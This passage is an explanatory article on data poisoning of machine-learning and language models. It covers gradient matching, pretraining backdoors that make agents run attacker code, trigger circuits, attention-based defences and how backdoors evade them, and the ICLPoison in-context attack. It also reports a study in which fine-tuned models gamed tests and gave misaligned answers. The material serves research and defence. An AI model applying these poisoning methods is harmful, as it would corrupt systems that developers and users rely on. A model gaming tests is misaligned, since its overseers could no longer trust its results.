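# Data poisoning attacks that exploit model mechanisms, including the poisoning of in-context learning

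## Data poisoning, in-context learning and what it means to exploit a mechanism

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds to the data a machine-learning system learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, other researchers attacked a spam filter by writing spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. After learning from those messages, the filter began to flag legitimate mail as well.

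Some poisoning attacks exploit how the model learns or predicts. The attacker picks one internal step, called a mechanism, and designs the poisoned data to disrupt it. Several recent attacks of this kind target in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from a few worked examples in its input without changing its weights (the numbers set during training).

### Poisoning and its neighbours

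Poisoning attacks have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, as the doctored spam did. A targeted attack makes the model produce an output the attacker chose, such as labelling a particular piece of malware "harmless". A backdoor adds a response to a chosen signal, called the trigger, and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour intact. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify attacks along these lines in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

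In BadNets, a 2017 backdoor attack on image classifiers, the attacker added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to one target class. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks require more access than other poisoning attacks, because the attacker must reach the training data and later the model's input. Researchers usually measure the strength of such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted.

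An evasion attack alters only the query, the new input that the model must answer, and leaves the learning data unchanged. For example, an attacker slightly changes the look of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past the restrictions its developer put on its outputs. In prompt injection, an application puts untrusted text in the same input as its instructions, and the attacker's text overrides those instructions. The injection is indirect when a third party plants the text in a web page or document that the model will read later.

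The boundaries between these attacks are less firm than the definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, so a false worked example in a prompt would not count. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, in which poison can enter wherever a language model takes in data, including pretraining, fine-tuning, in-context examples, retrieved documents and the stored memory of agents. The wider definition suits in-context learning better, since the model does learn from the examples in its prompt, even though its weights don't change.

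The wider usage makes poisoning harder to distinguish from other attacks. Examples, documents and query reach the model as one stretch of text, with no separate channel for instructions, so the attacks can no longer be distinguished by where they enter, only by what the altered text does. A false example acts as evidence about the task, an injected instruction acts as a command, and an evasion attack changes the query itself. One planted document can do two of these at once, and the NIST taxonomy classifies "knowledge base poisoning", the planting of documents in a store that a model searches, under indirect prompt injection.

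### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum. Slightly simplified:

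hidden state at layer ℓ = hidden state at layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a researcher can break that state down into the contributions of individual components and delete or replace one of them.

Attention moves information between tokens, and nothing else in the architecture does. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the position it is working on, and a key vector and a value vector for every position it can read from. (The query vector shares only its name with the query that a user wants answered.) It scores each position by how well the key matches the query vector:

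score of position j = (query vector · key vector of j) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head sums the value vectors using those weights. After the last layer, the readout turns the final hidden state of the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

In language models of this type, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A worked example early in the input can therefore affect the answer only if an attention head at a later position attends to it. Changing a word in that example first alters the hidden states at the word's own position and then, through attention, those at all later positions.

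### Three accounts of in-context learning

Brown and colleagues made in-context learning widely known in 2020 by showing that large language models could take on many tasks from examples alone, as *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt has two completed lines, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". Each completed line is a demonstration, an input together with its answer. GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability, although the prompt contained no instruction to name a nationality.

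Xie and colleagues explain this as inference about a latent concept, the unstated task or topic behind a text. In their theory, a model that learns to continue documents must work out what kind of document it is reading. A biography, for instance, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. Faced with a prompt, the model does the same thing, and its prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows:

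p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the model's answer given a particular concept. The second is the probability of that concept given the demonstrations. As demonstrations accumulate, the probability concentrates on one concept, and the average approaches that concept's answer.

The hard part of the proof is that prompts don't read like ordinary text. In a real biography, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues model each concept as a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits tokens. They then compare the prompt's likelihood under each rival concept with its likelihood under the true one. After n demonstrations, the ratio of the two is exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If each demonstration provides more evidence against a rival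 than the unusual format adds in error, r stays negative and the rival's weight approaches zero as n grows.

Their experiments used a small synthetic dataset with this structure. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context from it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, and the ability depended on the latent concepts in the pretraining data. Larger models did better in context even at the same pretraining loss. The theory does not explain this, because it assumes a model that has matched the pretraining distribution exactly, and under that assumption size should make no difference.

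An attacker can exploit the way evidence multiplies across demonstrations. Suppose two concepts start out equally likely and each honest demonstration favours the right one by four to one. Three honest demonstrations give odds of 64 to 1 for the right concept. Adding one poisoned demonstration that fits the wrong concept a hundred times better than the right one shifts the odds to 100 to 64 in favour of the wrong concept. The numbers are invented, but the theory implies this arithmetic, up to the errors from formatting.

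A different account holds that the model runs a learning algorithm on the demonstrations as it reads them. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits von Oswald and colleagues with the cleanest demonstration: one can build a single self-attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure that moves weights in the direction that most reduces the error. The algebra is short. Take a linear model that predicts w · x, start it at w = 0, and let it take one step of size η on the squared error over demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ). The weights become η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

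ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum if its keys are the demonstration inputs, its values are their answers and its query is the new input. Other researchers proved that suitable transformers can approximate several such steps on a broad class of problems, and can perform least squares and regularised regression.

These constructions are mostly proofs that the right weights exist. Transformers do behave like standard algorithms in some settings, but the constructions do not establish whether a large model trained on ordinary text does so. Where the account holds, an attacker can use it to plan precisely, because a false answer yⱼ enters the sum in proportion to its size and to the similarity between its input and the query.

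The remaining account starts from parts that researchers have found inside trained models. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which raises the probability of the same continuation. If "Polish" followed "Curie" earlier in the context, an induction head makes "Polish" more likely the next time "Curie" appears. More generally, on this account, attention heads retrieve matching material from the context and copy from it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning, partly because the heads appeared in small models at the same point in training as the ability.

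*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads as explanations of in-context learning. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that researchers can extract from function-vector heads. Adding it to the model's computation on a prompt without demonstrations gets the model to perform the task. The study tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average. The two kinds of head overlap little, but their scores correlate, so in the decisive runs Yin and Steinhardt disabled one kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other.

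In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it a great deal. Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion largely because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, while none changed in the other direction. Literal copying therefore seems to be a poor description of how larger models handle a few-shot task, though it may be a step in how they learn to do so.

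How do separate demonstrations combine into one function vector? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the final token could see only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the vector vᵢ that resulted. They then tried to rebuild the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), and the rebuilt vector recovered most of the original's effect when Wang and colleagues injected it into prompts without demonstrations. The main results come from Gemma-2-2b, a small model, on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Attention helps set how much each demonstration counts. On prompts that mixed clear and ambiguous demonstrations, the relevant heads gave more weight to the clear ones, and this preference disappeared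 when the researchers swapped in the keys of the other kind. They did not poison anything, but their result suggests that an attacker could change either the vector a demonstration contributes or the weight it receives.

The three accounts can all be true. Inference over concepts describes what a model computes, and attention heads are parts that might compute it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) makes this link explicit by using a single Bayesian model for the effects of both demonstrations and steering (changing a model's hidden states directly). The accounts also have similar formulas. In each, a demonstration adds a term to a sum (of log-likelihoods, gradient contributions or task vectors), but the accounts differ over what makes the term large.

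But these explanations of in-context learning may just as well hold in different models. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally, but in the large ones they did not. A transformer trained only on regression problems may well run something like gradient descent while a chatbot does not, so a poisoning result from one kind of model is weak evidence about another.

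### No training loss to attack

Classical poisoning has an obvious target. Training picks the weights that minimise a loss, a measure of error on the training data, and poison moves the point where that minimum lies. The attacker faces two nested problems:

choose poison P to maximise the attacker's goal on the model with weights θ̂, where θ̂ minimises the loss on the clean data plus P

Attacks on training follow this scheme or approximate it, often through the gradient. In-context learning has no inner problem. The weights θ are fixed before the attacker arrives, and the demonstrations act through a single pass of the network:

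choose altered demonstrations S′ to maximise the error of f(S′, x) on queries x, with θ fixed

The attacker can still try to maximise the model's error on a query, but this is difficult in practice. The attacker often has to alter the demonstrations before knowing which query will follow them. Words are discrete, so the attacker can't shift them by small amounts along a gradient, as one can with the brightness of a pixel. And if the model is available only through a commercial interface, the attacker can't inspect its internals and must craft the poison on a surrogate, a model open to inspection, and hope that it also works on the target. Designers of attacks have therefore looked for an intermediate quantity between the demonstrations and the answer, such as hidden states or attention weights, that matters for many queries at once.

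### Two questions for every case

He et al. list the ability to exploit model mechanisms among the key characteristics of data poisoning. This phrase needs a more precise definition, because poisoned data can do damage without exploiting any particular mechanism. Wrong labels should harm performance under all three accounts of in-context learning, so the fact that they do supports none of them. Barez et al. use "mechanism" to mean how a model's activations, and the transformations on them, are organised to produce a behaviour. Under this definition, one can ask of any attack whether its designers worked from an account of the mechanism, and whether an intervention shows that the damage occurs through that mechanism.

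An attack may not work the way its design suggests. Designers may start from a theory of hidden states and edit words in the demonstrations until those states change, yet succeed because the edited demonstrations no longer make sense. A crude attack that shuffles labels, designed without such a theory, may turn out to work through a few attention heads.

Measuring changes inside a model cannot by itself show which of them made a poisoning attack work. Poison that lowers accuracy will nearly always change both hidden states and attention, since the output depends on them, and the two changes would be expected to correlate whichever one did the harm. Intervening on a component is more informative. A researcher can run the poisoned prompt, restore one component's clean value, and check whether the right answer returns, or do the reverse by putting the poisoned value into a clean run. Both tests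 need a control, such as the same operation on random heads, because any large disturbance can spoil a prediction.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) gives a good reason to insist on this. Sabry and Belz trained some models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text, and others, with the same amount of computation, on text interspersed with short copying exercises meant to strengthen induction heads. The exercises reliably raised induction-head activity, but few-shot performance hardly changed on standard benchmarks, and on simple function tasks the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. When Sabry and Belz disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, the models trained without the exercises suffered the largest relative drop. They write that "eliciting a mechanism is not the same as making it load-bearing". The study concerns helpful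 data, but the lesson also applies to poisoning, where an attack may visibly change a component that contributes little to the damage.

Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that do the same job, so an intervention that restores a component will often recover only part of the lost accuracy. Studies should report how much they recover, because recovering nine tenths and recovering one tenth both show that the mechanism is involved but justify very different claims about what the attack exploits.

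He et al. doubt that attackers can often reach the data they would need, but argue that poisoning is also a way to study models, because it gives the researcher exact control over what changes in the data. As preliminary ideas, they suggest corrupting single steps in worked examples of reasoning to see which steps the model relies on, or planting triggers of varying length and rarity in fine-tuning data and then testing fragments of them to learn what a model memorises most readily. Research on attention heads already uses a simple form of poisoning in this way. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in a prompt's demonstrations, then replace one head's activation with its average from clean prompts. They count the heads that do most to restore the right answer as carrying the task.

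## Poisoning during training: gradients, shortcuts and reused attention heads

During training, the optimiser updates a model's weights by stepping against the gradient of the loss on the training data. An attacker who can work out the gradient an example will produce can choose examples for their effect on the weights, even ones that look harmless to a person.

### Matching the gradient

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to attack image classifiers. The attack is older, but its objective is defined directly in terms of the mechanism it exploits.

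In one example, an attacker wants a security system that classifies images of luggage to pass one particular suitcase as safe. The attacker can alter a small part of the training set, usually under 1%, and can change each pixel only slightly, so a human reviewer still sees correctly labelled pictures. The attacker knows the architecture of the victim's model but not its random starting weights or the order of the training data.

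Without these limits, the attacker would simply add the picture of the suitcase to the training set with the label "safe". Training would then follow the gradient of that mislabelled picture. Gradient matching imitates this gradient with other pictures, which keep their correct labels:

∇ loss(target image, false label) ≈ average of ∇ loss(poisoned image i, correct label i)

The sizes of gradients vary too much over training for the two sides to stay equal, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction. They minimise

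B = 1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the left-hand gradient and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images. The attacker first trains a clean model and freezes its weights, then picks some training images from the class that the target should end up in and adds small random perturbations to them. At each step, the attacker shifts, crops or flips the images at random, as the victim's training might, computes B, adjusts the pixels to lower it and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After several random starts, the attacker keeps the set with the lowest B.

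A short calculation shows why direction is enough. If the victim takes a small step of size α against the training gradient g, the attacker's loss changes by about

−α (g_target · g)

This is negative whenever the angle between the two gradients is below 90 degrees. The victim's normal training then also advances the attacker's goal. But g includes the clean images too, so the poison has to change the direction of a sum where few of the terms are poisoned.

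Gradient matching also takes far less compute than MetaPoison, an earlier attack. MetaPoison approximated the nested problem of poisoning by differentiating through several steps of training, which Geiping and colleagues estimated would take 8,893 passes through the training data. Gradient matching needs one trained model and roughly one further pass. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it made a standard network misclassify the chosen image by altering 0.1% of the training images, without changing any pixel by more than about 8 brightness levels.

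The attacker ensures the match only at the weights of the one frozen model, while the victim's network starts from different weights and passes through many others. The attack still works on newly trained networks, which suggests that the alignment carries over. The defence results also suggest this, since only strong differential privacy gave partial protection among the defences known in 2020. It limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds noise.

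### Easy features

Networks tend to rely on whichever feature of the data lowers the loss most easily. "Unlearnable examples", introduced for images in 2021, exploit this tendency. A data owner adds to each example a small perturbation that indicates its label. As the model fits the perturbation, the loss falls and the gradient becomes too small to teach the model much about the real content. Ordinary test data lack the perturbation, so the model does badly on them. This is untargeted poisoning, although its users usually want to keep others from training on their data without permission.

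The objective contains two minimisations:

minimise over weights θ: average over i of [ minimum over perturbations δᵢ of loss(f_θ(xᵢ with δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Gradient matching and this method both lower the training loss, but gradient matching causes the model to learn something false, while this method makes training so easy that the model learns very little.

For text classifiers, the perturbation can be a substituted word that is associated with one class. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles when the victim fine-tunes a large language model. Open-ended answers have no fixed classes that a word could indicate, and a pretrained model already has so much knowledge that a low training loss need not mean poor performance later.

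TextCloak therefore optimises the damage directly. A language model produces four versions of a training batch by rewriting the questions and leaving the answers unchanged. The system fine-tunes a fresh copy of a surrogate model on each version and measures the copy's loss on clean questions. The reward increases with this loss and is reduced if the rewrite strays too far in meaning or fluency. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rewriter towards the versions with the highest rewards.

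The effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, differed widely between benchmarks (scores in per cent):

| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
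| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |

On ARC-Challenge and MedQA, training on the rewritten text left the model much worse than no training. On RACE and MATH, it still gained more than half as much as it would have from the original text, so "unlearnable" is a poor description of those rewritten datasets. The ARC-Challenge figure is somewhat unstable, since the paper's ablation study gives 42.7% for the same method.

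Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 91.2% to 40.8% even when only 20% of the training questions were rewritten ones and the rest came from a similar clean dataset.

It is less clear whether TextCloak works through a shortcut. Its reward measures only damage, so any damaging rewrite earns it, whether or not it plants a shortcut. Older methods that plant shortcuts in text lowered the average score by less than three points, which gives little support to the idea that shortcuts alone explain TextCloak's larger drop. One could test this by rewriting the test questions in the same way as the training questions. If the fine-tuned model had learned to rely on a cue in the rewritten text, its accuracy should recover when the cue returns. Benchmark scores on clean questions cannot distinguish reliance on a cue from other kinds of harm, such as a disruption in how the model chooses between answer options.

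### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models are safer from poisoning because they train on more data. They should be if an attack's strength depends on the share of the training data that the attacker controls, which is how researchers used to describe it. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the training data with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

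The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The number needed did not rise with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

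Souly and colleagues noticed that the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but leave the idea to future work. It could explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, since more clean data adds steps between the poisoned ones without removing any.

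In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours, gibberish output and a change of language, before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic later training.

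Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this, for a more dangerous behaviour, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. They used only clean data for the later stages of supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's code.

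Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 attempts, which favors the attacker. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary work, the attack succeeded against the largest agent on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning and on 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rates for the two smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. A rare string worked much less well as a trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% in the largest agent.

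The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. Documents that stated the rule in plain prose gave the 92.7%, while imitated conversations that showed the behaviour gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training may overwrite a learned pattern of response without correcting something the model has absorbed as a fact, but the comparison alone does not test this explanation.

In single runs with the rare trigger, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005% of the data also lowered final success from 20.0% to 1.4%. The lower dose was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, so 250 documents will clearly not plant every kind of backdoor. This result does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues never varied the size of the training set.

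### When clean data strengthen the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data do little to stop a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor forms only if the training data also include clean examples.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these lists in the training data, the student answered in German on 72.0% of test prompts that mentioned the name and never on prompts that did not.

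Longer training does not explain the result. When the student trained on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps, it still gave no German answers. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, it answered in German at most 4.0% of the time. When Clarke and colleagues held the training set at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero with all-clean data and with all-poisoned data, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned.

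They explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the teacher's trait. Training tends to prefer small changes to the weights. The task fills most of the prompt and the name only a little of it, so attributing the trait to the task takes a smaller change. A later chat prompt that contains the name but no list of numbers then has no effect. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The expected strength of the trait on chat prompts with the trigger is

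L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to about 0.76.

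Several experiments support the idea that the clean data work by contrast. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions also reduced the rate of German answers to zero.

An image classifier gave similar results. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The classifier then classified 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images from the other classes lowered it to 6.2%.

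The regression model does not explain some findings. Clarke and colleagues tested a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which never learned the German backdoor when they trained it with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimiser. With the usual optimiser, it learned the backdoor even from poisoned lists alone, once there were about 50,000 of them. Nearly all the language experiments used a light form of fine-tuning on two small models.

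These results are compatible with the finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, every harmful request with a trigger had a counterpart without one, which the model learned to refuse. The training data therefore contained the contrast between triggered and untriggered requests from the start, and extra clean data could add little to it.

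A developer who audits a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may miss harm that the batch causes when mixed with clean data. Clarke and colleagues show this with inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which the training prompt openly asks for an unwanted behaviour so that the model will not show it unprompted. They fine-tuned a model on examples of gaming a test, each paired with such a prompt, and then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, against 4.3% before training. When clean examples with a normal prompt made up 80% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%.

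### Triggers that act through ordinary language heads

These experiments show when a model learns to respond to a trigger, but not which parts of the model produce the response. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for those parts in GAPERON, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. GAPERON's developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. A fixed sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

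Lasnier and colleagues gave the models English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one of the same length. They replaced one attention head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output from real-trigger runs, and measured how much more likely this made the first word of the French or German continuation. The heads with the largest effect are the trigger heads. To find the heads that normally handle output language, they repeated the test without triggers, replacing a head's output on English passages with its average output on French or German ones.

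The two lists shared three to six of their top ten heads, depending on the model and language (reported as a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for random choice). The head with the strongest overlap usually produced similar outputs whether the French came from a trigger or from a French passage, and the same was true for German.

Replacing whole layers showed that the information that a real trigger is present forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, mostly at the trigger's last token. The heads that act on this information are mainly in later layers. The models therefore seem to recognise the trigger early and then use existing mechanisms to change the language.

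Because the replacement experiments intervene on the model, they establish that the shared heads can carry the switch, at least as far as the first word, but they don't show whether the models need these heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled them, models of all three sizes predicted German text worse than when random heads were disabled. For French, this happened only in the smallest model. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the bigger models other ways to produce French. Even the German result is hard to interpret, because disabling the heads also worsened predictions of German text that no trigger had caused. This shows that the model needs the heads to write German, and without that ability a trigger for German would fail whichever components carried the switch.

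The poison in GAPERON consisted only of text that changed language after the trigger. This text did not target any particular attention head, so the reuse of heads resulted from ordinary training rather than an attacker's plan.

An attacker who controls the training process can directly choose which attention heads respond to the trigger. Lyu's dissertation *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025) first describes how the attention of certain heads in backdoored classifiers shifts from meaningful words to the trigger. It then turns this observation into an attack, the Trojan Attention Loss, an extra term in the training loss that encourages selected heads to attend to the trigger. Lyu added it to ten existing backdoor attacks on BERT, an older language model, and it raised their success at almost every amount of poisoned data. Because the attacker must change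 the loss, the attack is open to people who train a model themselves and pass it on, but not to someone who can only plant documents on the web.

### Defences that inspect attention

If triggers distort attention, a defender can look for the distortion. PURE, an early defence of this kind, removes heads with abnormal attention. It works best when the trigger is a single word, because attention to a sentence or a style is more spread out.

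Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that when a backdoored model reads a trigger, many of its heads attend to the input in nearly the same way. Their method flags heads whose attention closely resembles another head's and that strongly influence the loss. It trains the flagged heads to imitate the average attention of the safe ones, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with the lowest learning rate for the flagged heads.

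On two models with 7 billion parameters, the method cut the success rates of three attacks on text generation from 86–99% to 9–26%. It also beat PURE on triggers that consist of sentence structure. Against one such attack on BERT, 15.7% of attempts still succeeded, compared with 35.3% under PURE. Aligning the heads accounted for most of the method's effect, but without the final fine-tuning it could lower BERT's accuracy on clean text by several points.

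Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, leave the weights alone and correct attention while the model reads the input. Their method, TIARA, measures how strongly each head concentrates on a few words:

concentration = log(number of content words) − entropy of the attention over them

The result is zero when attention is spread evenly and largest when it all falls on one word. The method counts tokens rather than words and leaves out punctuation, which attracts attention in healthy models too. Where attention is unusually concentrated, TIARA flattens the weights by raising them to a power below one and rescaling them. For example, a power of one half changes weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25.

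TIARA lowered average attack success from 96.9% to 11.5% across three models, four attacks and three tasks. Performance on clean data fell by at most 3.8 points on any dataset. In the same comparison, average attack success was 15.1% with the method of Jin and colleagues and 18.7% with clean demonstrations placed before the input.

As a control, Fan and colleagues also applied the same amount of change to different parts of one model's attention. Attack success fell to 10.6% when they changed the most concentrated parts, but only to 61.4% when they chose parts at random. This is good evidence that the four attacks depend on concentrated attention.

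It is less clear that either defence would work on a backdoor like those in GAPERON, and neither study tests one. Although the trigger uses ordinary heads, those heads may still behave unusually when it is present. Lasnier and colleagues compared the heads' outputs, not their attention patterns. If the late language heads read the signal directly from the trigger's last token, their attention should be concentrated there and TIARA might detect it. But if earlier layers have already spread the signal over the rest of the passage, the same heads could pick it up with normal attention.

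Attackers can also train a backdoor to keep attention looking normal. Fan and colleagues trained backdoors to avoid their own defence, TIARA, either by spreading attention out or by moving it to punctuation and similar tokens. Against TIARA, mild versions of these two attacks succeeded 15.3% and 26.6% of the time, and the strongest versions 62.4% and 56.0%. But the strongest versions worked less often on an undefended model and noticeably lowered its accuracy on clean inputs.

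Permanently repairing the heads is also risky when the model relies on them for other tasks. Making a language head imitate the average safe head could damage the model's German along with the trigger, and fine-tuning to restore the German might also restore the trigger's route. For French, changing a few heads may not stop the trigger if the larger models do have other routes. The GAPERON models are public, so researchers could test both defences on them, provided they measure performance in ordinary French and German as well as attack success.

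## ICLPoison: changing a few words to distort a model's hidden states

Attacks on training change a model's weights. An attacker who can alter only the demonstrations in a prompt can instead target the hidden states that the model computes as it processes the prompt. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, ICLPoison, which makes at most five small changes to the text of each demonstration and does not change its answer.

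Earlier research found that a model can answer correctly from the hidden state of a prompt's last token, taken from certain intermediate layers, which suggests that this state contains a summary of the demonstrations. In a preliminary test that is not in the published paper, He and colleagues added random noise to a model's hidden states. Noise at all layers lowered accuracy more than noise at one layer, so ICLPoison tries to disturb every layer at once. The test is weak support for the attack, because noise at every layer is also more noise overall, and an edited sentence may change the hidden states quite differently from random noise.

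### The attacker's position

In the study, a user keeps a pool of labelled examples and draws a few at random as demonstrations for each query. The attacker can add poisoned examples to this pool. For instance, a hospital might alter health records to increase its revenue, and an AI system might later use those records as demonstrations. The attacker wants to lower accuracy in general, but doesn't know the queries, the model, the number of demonstrations or the template that joins them. The attacker crafts the poisoned examples using an open model as a surrogate.

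### Measuring the distortion

The attacker works on one demonstration at a time. The prompt consists of the demonstration followed by a stand-in query, with an arrow between each input and its answer. The last token is therefore the arrow after the query, where the model is about to answer. The attacker records the hidden state of this arrow at every layer, edits the demonstration's text, runs the model again and compares the two sets of states. At layer ℓ, with h for the original state and h′ for the new one, the distance is

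d_ℓ = ‖ h_ℓ / ‖h_ℓ‖ − h′_ℓ / ‖h′_ℓ‖ ‖

Dividing each vector by its length makes layers with large and small values comparable. It also means that only direction counts, since the distance between two vectors of length one is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. The result ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The attacker then looks for the edit that makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible:

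choose the edit to maximise min over ℓ of d_ℓ

Suppose a model has three layers with hidden states of two numbers each, and the attacker compares two edits:

| Layer | Clean state | After edit A | Distance | After edit B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
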